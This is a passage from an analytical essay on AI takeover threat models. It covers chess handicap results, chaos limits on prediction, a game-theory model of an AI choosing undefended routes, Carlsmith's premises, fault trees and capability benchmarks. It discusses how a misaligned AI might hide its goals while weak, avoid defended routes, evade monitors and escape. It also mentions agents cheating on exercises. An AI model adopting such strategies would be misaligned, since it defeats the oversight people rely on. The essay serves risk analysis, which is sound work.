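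Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where an opponent wins with an option that people didn't imagine and wouldn't have understood even if they had seen it in advance. Its example is an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

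Much smaller gaps in knowledge than the one between humans and a more capable AI have made an opponent's methods hard to identify. In 1943 Allied aircraft began finding German submarines with a new short-wavelength radar, which the submarines' warning receivers couldn't detect. For a time the German navy blamed its losses on the receivers, thinking that the aircraft were following signals from them. It made this mistake even though both sides had good physicists and the Germans knew about radar in general.

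How often an AI could do this depends on how much remains to be discovered. Yampolskiy collects arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising, so an AI might find more. People in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated twentieth-century methods, which is a reason to doubt that we now know all the important facts. But we understand some subjects much better. Chemists have good reason to think that even the cleverest chemist couldn't turn lead into gold with an ordinary chemical reaction.

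This makes the possibility more serious for weapons and persuasion than for, say, the amount of electricity a data centre needs. It also means a complete list of the routes known today could omit the one an AI would use.

### How much extra material beats a chess engine

Confidence that Stockfish will win depends on it starting with the usual pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, the physicist who reviewed diamond-like nanotechnology, tested how much of an advantage a weaker player would need to beat Stockfish. titotal is an ordinary club-level player with an estimated rating of 1100, against about 3549 for Stockfish 14. At those ratings, titotal would have about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an equal game. The table shows the results when Stockfish started with pieces missing, with material counted in the usual point values.

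| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | Result for titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 8% | Lost every game |
| A rook | 14% | One win in about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won about half |
| A queen | 30% | Won about 90% |

With an extra queen, titotal played safely and exchanged pieces whenever possible. Each exchange left Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps and made the extra queen matter more. Exchanging all the knights and bishops raised titotal's material advantage from 30% to 50%. Removing an opponent's options can therefore make up for being unable to predict which one it would choose.

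The extra rook helped titotal much less than its point value suggests. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms in the opening. By the time the rook could be used, titotal had lost most of the lead. Humanity's armies and factories might likewise help little if people didn't realise they were in a conflict until late.

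titotal concludes that there is always some disadvantage in resources too great for intelligence to overcome. That is convincing, but Stockfish probably makes the necessary disadvantage look smaller than it is. It plays as though its opponent will always find the best reply, which is a poor way to play from a losing position against somebody who makes mistakes.

Leela, another chess engine, has versions designed for these handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that they learned by playing against programs that imitate humans, and that they win by exploiting human weaknesses. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* rates the version that starts without a queen at about 1800 in games of moderate length on the website Lichess. titotal's rating for such games was 1600. By the formula above, titotal would score about 24% against this version,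 compared with the 90% titotal scored against Stockfish with the same advantage.

Some much stronger players have also lost to Leela. In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up a queen for a knight. This leaves the human with 20% more material, and at that level a human in Leela's position would normally resign. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which allowed the players about three minutes each. The organiser then allowed players an extra second per move. In more than 400 further games, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast-chess players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14.

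That extra second reduced Leela's performance by more than 100 rating points, and the organiser expects it to decline further as players get more time. The results may also exaggerate Leela's strength, since the person who compiled the LeelaPieceOdds data tends to win more often than the data predicts. With a large enough handicap, Leela can lose even to near-beginners. A reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games beat it on the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights.

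Which side wins depends on which is cleverer, but also on how large an advantage the other side has, how much time that side has to think, and how well the cleverer side understands its opponent's weaknesses. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing might understand human weaknesses quite well.

titotal doesn't claim to know what would correspond to an extra queen in a conflict with AI. Secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, an AI that people caught early might face every army in the world while still relying on humans for its electricity, and it is hard to outthink a missile heading for a data centre. People might also have the help of a less capable AI that they could trust. One reader replied that catching the AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, because a capable one wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak.

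According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The chess results support that judgement, because they show that skill can overcome a surprisingly large disadvantage but give no way to measure the disadvantage an AI would have.

### What no intelligence could predict

Some things are unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the simple example of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The ball's motion follows elementary geometry, but small errors in predicting it grow very quickly.

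Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance, e. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes a part of its surface that is tilted differently, by an angle of at least e/R, where R is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles this angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disk, its path is off by at least:

e × 2L/R

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. In 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows about 244 million times to 2.4 cm, enough for the ball to miss the next disk.

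Better instruments hardly help. A person who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after about three bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within about the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine. Heninger takes that width as the limit set by quantum mechanics. The limit is actually much finer for an object as heavy as a pinball, but even aiming ten million times more precisely again would add only ten more bounces.

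*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies chaos theory to AI takeover. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Detailed weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on the historical climate. If human brains are partly chaotic too, an AI couldn't always predict how a person would respond to what it said, and would find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term. Heninger and Johnson show that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but how far this affects whole brains and human behaviour is still unknown.

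This is a good reason to doubt any takeover plan that depends on a long chain of exact human reactions. In Clymer's story, for example, U3 has to trick two governments into a war, and small accidents can affect how such a crisis develops. No strategist could have counted on the driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 that brought Archduke Franz Ferdinand within a few feet of his assassin. But many people had expected the great powers to go to war eventually, and someone who wanted a war could have prepared for several possible triggers.

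An AI could also avoid the unpredictable parts. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp they can hit reliably, instead of letting it bounce around the disks. An AI could also correct its course as it went. If it advised a minister every day, it could respond to the minister's current mood and wouldn't need to predict it months ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that the overall pattern remains predictable even in many chaotic systems, though in some the pattern also changes unpredictably.

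*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the related argument that more intelligence is of limited benefit past a certain point, because examining the growing number of possibilities takes exponentially more resources. But even if such a limit exists, people may not be close to it, so an AI might still predict events considerably better than they do. Chaos makes some routes less attractive to an AI but doesn't rule out every route. It also makes the AI's choice of route harder for people to forecast, since that choice may depend on accidents that the AI couldn't foresee either.

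### Testing a forecast that names no route

If nobody can say how an AI would win, it is fair to ask how anyone could tell that the forecast of a win was wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a version of this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they wrote at Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labour.

Their main target is the book's theory of AI goals. They argue that a theory of how training shapes AI should predict something about today's systems, and that one which doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't include, and rarely catch it plotting against humanity. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison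 everyone, but that isn't a plausible explanation without specific evidence.

The objection is an even bigger problem for a forecast about routes. If somebody shows that an AI couldn't build nanotechnology or win over an army, a person who expects it to win by some unknown method can still expect it to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have answered the essay directly. But Yudkowsky had dealt with a similar complaint in March 2024, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. In the dialogue, the spokesman for an investment fund points out that investors who withdrew their money after two years all got back 144% of it. A critic thinks the fund is a fraud, paying old investors with new investors' money, but can't say when it will collapse. The spokesman calls the critic's theory unfalsifiable. The critic replies that an honest fund and a fraudulent one would both have made these payments,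 so you can't tell from the payments which kind this fund is.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of a coin. A single toss could refute someone who says the coin always lands heads but not someone who says it is fair, yet that doesn't make the first claim more likely to be true.

These examples show that a forecast can be reasonable even if nobody can test it soon, but not that the book's forecast is reasonable. People know about investment fraud because many funds have collapsed, and about fair coins because they have tossed a lot of them. The Stockfish example has the same weakness. People are sure Stockfish will win because it has won so many games, but they have no such record of superintelligences competing with humanity.

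An end result is sometimes easier to predict than the steps before it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Physicists are confident of this because they have measured enormous numbers of identical atoms. A forecast of takeover needs other evidence, and smaller contests could provide some of it.

AISI's Zero Energy test was one such contest. Someone who bet that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed probably couldn't have predicted its route through the network, but would have won every time. The same bet on GPT-5.6 Sol would always have lost. People can therefore test a forecast that names no route, as long as they agree on what counts as success. However, Zero Energy tested hacking skill against an undefended network, which is very different from testing whether an AI could overthrow a government.

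Barnett and colleagues think there will be time to learn from such evidence. They expect AI to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft today, it would be hard for anyone to shut down but couldn't take over the world. The attacks on real people in July 2026 could be early evidence from that stage. But the agents seem to have been trying to finish an exercise by improper means, which resembles the cheating that Barnett and colleagues already considered a plausible risk. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cheating as support for their own theory, so the incident does little to settle the dispute.

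### Avoiding the defended route

A misaligned AI could also be hard to predict without being cleverer than people. If people defend the route they consider most dangerous, the AI has a reason to choose another. In 1944 the shortest way for the Allies to invade France was across the Strait of Dover to the Pas-de-Calais, where the German defences were strongest. The Allies landed in Normandy instead, and used fake radio traffic and dummy equipment to keep German troops waiting at Calais for weeks afterwards.

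A simple game with made-up numbers shows how this affects a forecast. An attacker has two routes, A and B, and the defender can defend only one. An attack on an undefended route succeeds with probability 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, and an attack on a defended route always fails. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| | Defender protects A | Defender protects B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 0 | 0.9 |
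| Attacker uses B | 0.3 | 0 |

If the attacker always used A, the better route, the defender would always protect it and every attack would fail. But if the defender always protected A, the attacker would switch to B and succeed 30% of the time. Both sides therefore do better by being unpredictable.

Let p be the probability that the attacker uses A. If the defender protects A, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − p). If the defender protects B, it succeeds with probability 0.9p. The defender will choose whichever is lower, so the attacker does best by making them equal:

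0.3(1 − p) = 0.9p, so 0.3 = 1.2p and p = 0.25

The attacker uses A only a quarter of the time, and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

The defender can do a similar calculation. Let q be the probability that it protects A. An attack on A then succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − q) and an attack on B with probability 0.3q. These are equal, at 0.225, when q = 0.75. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form an equilibrium.

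Route A is three times as good as route B when undefended, but the attacker uses B three times as often. B also accounts for three quarters of successful attacks. Even someone who knew all the numbers and both sides' reasoning could say only that B was more likely, and if they predicted B, they would be wrong a quarter of the time.

Improving the stronger route, A, makes the attacker use it slightly less. If A were certain to succeed when undefended, the attacker would use it about 23% of the time, and the overall chance of success would rise only from 22.5% to 23.1%. If B's chance doubled to 0.6 instead, the overall chance would rise to 36%. So improvements in the neglected second-best route may deserve more attention than further improvements in the most feared one.

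Extra routes also help the attacker. Adding a third route as weak as B raises the overall chance of success to about 26%, and the attacker then uses A only one time in seven. The writer Gwern similarly argues that a critic who wants to show that a technological goal is unreachable has to rule out every way of reaching it. But an AI that failed to take over might not get another chance, whereas inventors can usually try again after a failure.

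The game leaves out what the AI would lose by failing. An AI with a 22.5% chance of success might prefer to wait, bargain or keep working for people. In the game, each defence is also perfect, the attacker can use only one route, and both sides have the same correct estimates. In reality, defenders can partly protect several routes, and one safeguard may block many of them. For example, securing the computers an AI runs on would interfere with almost anything it tried.

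An AI might also know more than the attacker in the game does. If it could find out which route people were defending before it chose, their best strategy would be to always defend A, which would hold its chance of success to 30%. The result would be the same if people didn't know that B existed. The attacker would then use B every time, and anyone who knew about B could predict its choice.

This reasoning applies only when an opponent is planning the takeover. Humans could also lose control without anyone planning it, for example if companies hand over decisions to AI because their competitors have. That outcome might still be hard to predict, but people could study the pressures behind it without having to outguess an opponent who is choosing a route around their defences.

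## Why stories, lists and tests do not yield a ranking of routes

Even without knowing which route a misaligned AI would choose, researchers can try to estimate how likely each one is to work. They have written detailed stories, listed possible routes, multiplied the probabilities of their steps and tested current models for the abilities a takeover would require. These methods help people prepare, but they don't show which route is most likely to succeed, and studying any single route more carefully wouldn't change that.

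### Detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

*AI 2027* is persuasive partly because each event leads naturally to the next. But each added event also makes the whole story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10). With 20 such steps, it is about 1%.

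In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people overlook this. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared a lot about discrimination. Then they asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

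Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

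People make fewer of these mistakes when they think in counts. In another of the experiments, 65% of participants estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. When participants were asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% gave a higher figure for the combination. Forecasters could ask in how many of 100 imagined futures an AI takes over, and in how many of those it starts a war first.

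A route with a vivid published story may therefore seem more likely than one nobody has written about. Lifland expects most of the details of *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, to be wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about their own story about Sable.

A particular story of AI takeover can be unlikely without the general danger being unlikely. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to the first nuclear test in July 1945. People then had good reason to worry about nuclear weapons, even though anyone who tried to predict how the weapons would threaten the world would almost certainly have got it wrong. For example, one of today's main worries is a war between India and Pakistan, and Pakistan didn't exist in 1945.

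### How many routes there are

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, accepts that the usual story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, contains too many specific details. But Sotala argues that many other stories also end in catastrophe, and only one has to come true.

An AI might be able to take over with only a few crucial abilities, such as hacking or manipulation, without being better than people at everything. It might not have to escape, since its developers could release it themselves to make money, because they trusted it too much, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. A company might also keep an AI officially confined but follow all its advice, because the AI had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by overruling it.

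Sotala lists the options under several headings. The broadest are two levels of power the AI might reach, four sources of its abilities, three ways to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several, which makes 48 combinations. The finer options include nine sources and nine ways to gain autonomy, which makes 324. Some of these combinations make little sense, but a person who spread a 10% total chance of catastrophe evenly over all 324 would give each one about 0.03%.

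Sotala's argument is a good reply to someone who dismisses the danger because one story is far-fetched, but it doesn't show how large the total probability is or which combinations account for most of it.

### Adding up the routes

We can't combine separate estimates into a total without knowing how the routes are related. For example, if each of seven routes has a 10% chance of working when an AI tries it, the chance that at least one would work could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

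| Relationship between the routes | Chance that at least one works | The same chance if people block one route |
|---|---|---|
| All seven work in exactly the same circumstances | 10% | 10% |
| All seven need a condition that has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance | 20% | 20% |
| The seven are independent | 52% | 47% |
| No two ever work in the same circumstances | 70% | 60% |

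If seven independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^7, or about 48%, which leaves a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. Most real routes are not independent, because they share important conditions. Nearly all routes that involve a deliberate plan need an AI that has harmful long-term goals and can hide them. Without such an AI, these routes all fail together, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is probably much lower than 52%. If such an AI exists, several routes may be available at once, and blocking one may hardly help.

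Ranking routes by how likely each is to work can give a different order from ranking them by how likely a takeover is to happen that way. If four routes would all work, a takeover would follow whichever one the AI chose, and the AI might avoid the most obvious one because people are defending it.

### How the grouping changes the ranking

Even if everyone agreed on all the probabilities, the ranking would depend on how they grouped the routes. Suppose that, if a takeover happens, there is a 45% chance that it comes through the economy, 30% through hacking and 25% through persuasion. Economic routes then rank first. If they are split into companies handing over decisions (25%) and robots replacing workers (20%), hacking ranks first, even though the underlying probabilities have not changed.

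Neither grouping is wrong. A government deciding how to regulate companies might group the economic routes together, while an engineer designing safeguards for robots would separate them. But asking which route is most likely makes little sense without saying what counts as one route.

Most detailed stories also combine several methods, so the same events can belong in different categories. The table breaks down three of the stories by how the AI gets started, overcomes human resistance and keeps itself running afterwards.

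| Story | How the AI starts | How it overcomes resistance | How it keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Doing research inside an AI company | Governments come to depend on its advice | Robots and factories |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Escaping to outside computers | An engineered disease | Survivors hand their work to AI |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Taking control of its company's computers and setting up copies outside | A war and engineered diseases | Human survivors, then robots |

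*AI 2027* could be classified as a story about AI companies, political influence or robots. Disease is the most common method if we classify all three stories by how the AI overcomes resistance, but it doesn't appear at all if we classify them by how the AI starts its takeover.

A ranking of routes also depends on whether it covers all catastrophes or only takeovers. Sotala separates an AI that could dominate the world from one that could only do enormous damage, such as killing ten million people. An AI with little chance of winning might still attack if it expected a rival AI to attack first. Such attacks might be among the most likely AI catastrophes even though few of them would end in a takeover.

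### Drawing the routes as a tree

Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power stations use fault trees, which start with a disaster and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Events are joined by AND gates, which require every event below them to happen, or OR gates, which require only one. Building a fault tree forces people to specify how events are related, which a list of routes leaves out.

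Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Near the top, six conditions must all hold:

1. Self-improvement of this kind is possible.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
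6. Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Further down, the tree has alternatives, such as different ways to build the first AI and different ways for containment to fail. It also shows where people could intervene, for example by having a board review risky research.

Barrett and Baum didn't assign any probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In one part of the tree, they also couldn't decide which gates to use. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into an AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves. Any one of these might be enough to prevent disaster, or developers might need all four. If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is less than 1% if one working measure is enough, and 76% if all four are needed.

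Better estimates of the 30% would probably make a much smaller difference. The tree is therefore useful for finding out what people disagree about. But it can't rank the routes covered here, partly because it starts from a self-improving AI and leaves out gradual loss of control. It also doesn't divide the AI's rise to power into hacking, weapons, persuasion and so on.

### Multiplying the premises

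In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand their situation well enough to seek power. He divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises, estimated the probability of each one assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Lifland used the same premises in a 2022 response and got 30%.

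| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until humans permanently lose power | 40% | 80% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
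| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** |

Lifland and Carlsmith agree on two premises, and Lifland's estimates for the other four are between 1.1 and 2 times as high. These differences multiply, so Lifland's total is almost six times Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the work, a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

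In comments on the draft, Nate Soares gave a figure of 77% and said that even this seemed a bit low. He objected, among other things, to the method, which he thought invites the "multi-stage fallacy". People who divide a claim into many stages tend to avoid very high probabilities, because each one looks overconfident by itself. If ten stages each have a 98% chance, their combined probability is 82%, but someone who never goes above 90% for any stage will get 35% or less. People may also forget that the later stages assume the earlier ones have happened. For instance, an AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power is probably more capable than the AI they would normally picture.

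Lifland also worried that the premises lead people to consider whether one particular system would take over, when what matters is whether any developer releases a system that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

Carlsmith accepted that dividing an argument into premises can bias the estimate, but replied in a discussion of the draft that not dividing it can hide how many things have to be true. That seems right, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters show. He also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much of the bias because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

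People can underestimate the probability when they work through a chain of premises and overestimate it when they hear a good story, and nobody knows how to correct for both errors. Soares thought that most of the gap between 5% and 77% came from real disagreement about AI, which no change of method would remove. None of this helps much with ranking routes, because the fifth premise groups together every way that humans might lose power.

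### Forecasts without a track record

Nobody can check forecasts of artificial general intelligence until it arrives, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for RAND. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from ones that had already failed. They also found that the most influential forecasting models usually come from one person or small team, and that other researchers have seldom tried to reproduce them.

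The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the late-2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, a similar idea, was 2116. Routes to takeover are harder to define than either of these, so small changes in wording might easily alter a ranking.

Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. If *AI 2027* convinced companies to watch their internal models more closely, takeover from inside a company would become less likely. The forecast might then look mistaken because people had acted on it.

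Sarma and colleagues recommend using scenarios as military planners do, to prepare for events that are plausible, would matter a lot and have had too little preparation, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. This is sensible advice for a government that has to act soon, but following it means preparing for several routes without knowing which is most likely. Their review is mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, and there is even less evidence on how it might take over.

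The most important missing evidence is a base rate, meaning a record of how often something has happened in similar cases. Safety engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because thousands of pumps have failed. No AI has taken over, so there are no past cases to sort by route.

Researchers could use human history instead, but the answer would depend on which part of it they chose. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Thousands of self-spreading computer programs have appeared since the 1980s, and none has taken control of a country. This is weak evidence that an AI would do better with political allies than with hacking, because people planned the coups to take power, while hardly anyone wrote a self-spreading program for that purpose.

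### What tests of current models can add

An alternative to these unreliable forecasts is to measure what AI can do. The campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, a site that links nine dangerous capabilities to four takeover scenarios. The capabilities come from a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. For each one, the site reports the best result on a public test and projects future scores from past progress. The table gives the scores on the site's *Benchmarks* page around March 2026.

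| Capability | Test | Best score | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
| Hacking | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
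| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Self-replication | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |

The tests in this table have different scales, and nobody knows what score on any of them would make a takeover possible, so the scores can't be used to rank the dangers. For example, a score of 68% for self-replication and 23% for political strategy doesn't mean that AI is closer to escaping than to winning political power.

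The planning score shows how arbitrary the scales can be. METR measures how long a task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was nearly five hours. TakeOverBench originally counted eight hours as 100%, which would have given the model about 60%. In January 2026 the site raised the 100% mark to 40 hours, so the same ability scored 12%.

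Some of the tests also measure what matters only indirectly. ForecastBench tests whether a model can predict events, which is only a small part of gaining political influence. The number of dangers also depends partly on how they are grouped, since the site divides weapons into chemical and biological. The site has no entry for deception, which was on the 2023 list.

Tests go out of date quickly. Three of the nine scores were more than a year old, and the self-replication score was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A test can also become too easy to be informative as models improve. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to the 90% that human experts score. Sarma and colleagues note that many models have since reached the high 80s, so the test hardly separates them. Models may also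 have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 could guess a missing MMLU answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it remembered some of the questions.

### Abilities that several routes share

Better tests would still have trouble telling routes apart. Suppose someone gives takeover from inside a company a 5% chance, escape a 3% chance and persuasion a 2% chance. Then a new test shows that AI has become much better at long-term planning, and they double all three estimates. The total rises from 10% to 20%, but the order stays the same. If a test of self-replication instead led them to double only the estimate for escape, escape would move into first place with 6%.

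A test helps rank the routes only if the ability it measures matters more for some routes than for others. Planning, deception and understanding one's own situation help with nearly every deliberate takeover. Self-replication and weapons expertise are more specific to certain routes, but a high score on either shows only that one step has become easier. An AI that can copy itself may still fail to escape because it can't get enough computing power, and a weapon may be useless to an AI that needs human workers.

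The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues has a similar limitation. They gave six of the eight properties they examined the same grade, "weakly plausible". They chose not to combine the grades into an estimate for loss of control, because the properties might all be necessary without being sufficient, and there is no tested model of how they fit together.

Uuk and colleagues' result for situational awareness is especially hard to compare with TakeOverBench. Situational awareness has the highest score of any capability on the site, but it is the only property they thought the evidence counted against. One reason for the difference is that they looked at older models. They also questioned whether the Situational Awareness Dataset, the test behind the site's 85%, measures this ability in particular, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on general knowledge. Their verdict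 would have been "highly implausible" with stricter grading and "weakly plausible" with more generous grading.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined several measurements with some success. It scored 13 models on harmful motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. The researchers then ran the models through 400 simulated scenarios in which an AI could pursue a harmful aim without its monitor noticing. Models with higher combined scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages.

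This is encouraging for working out which models need the most caution. But the researchers built each scenario from the same kinds of behaviour that the score measures, which probably makes the match closer than it would be in the real world. The score also predicts only which models misbehave more, not how a misbehaving model would take over.

Some routes are much easier to test than others. A laboratory can check in a few days whether a model can break into a simulated network, but not whether a minister will stop questioning an AI's advice after five years, or whether companies will find it too expensive to keep human managers. A model could show no ability to deceive or replicate itself in any test while companies went on giving it more to decide. Uuk and colleagues warn that dangers with complicated causes may appear less well supported than simpler ones even when they are just as serious.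 Their own review leaves out cases where people gradually hand over decisions.
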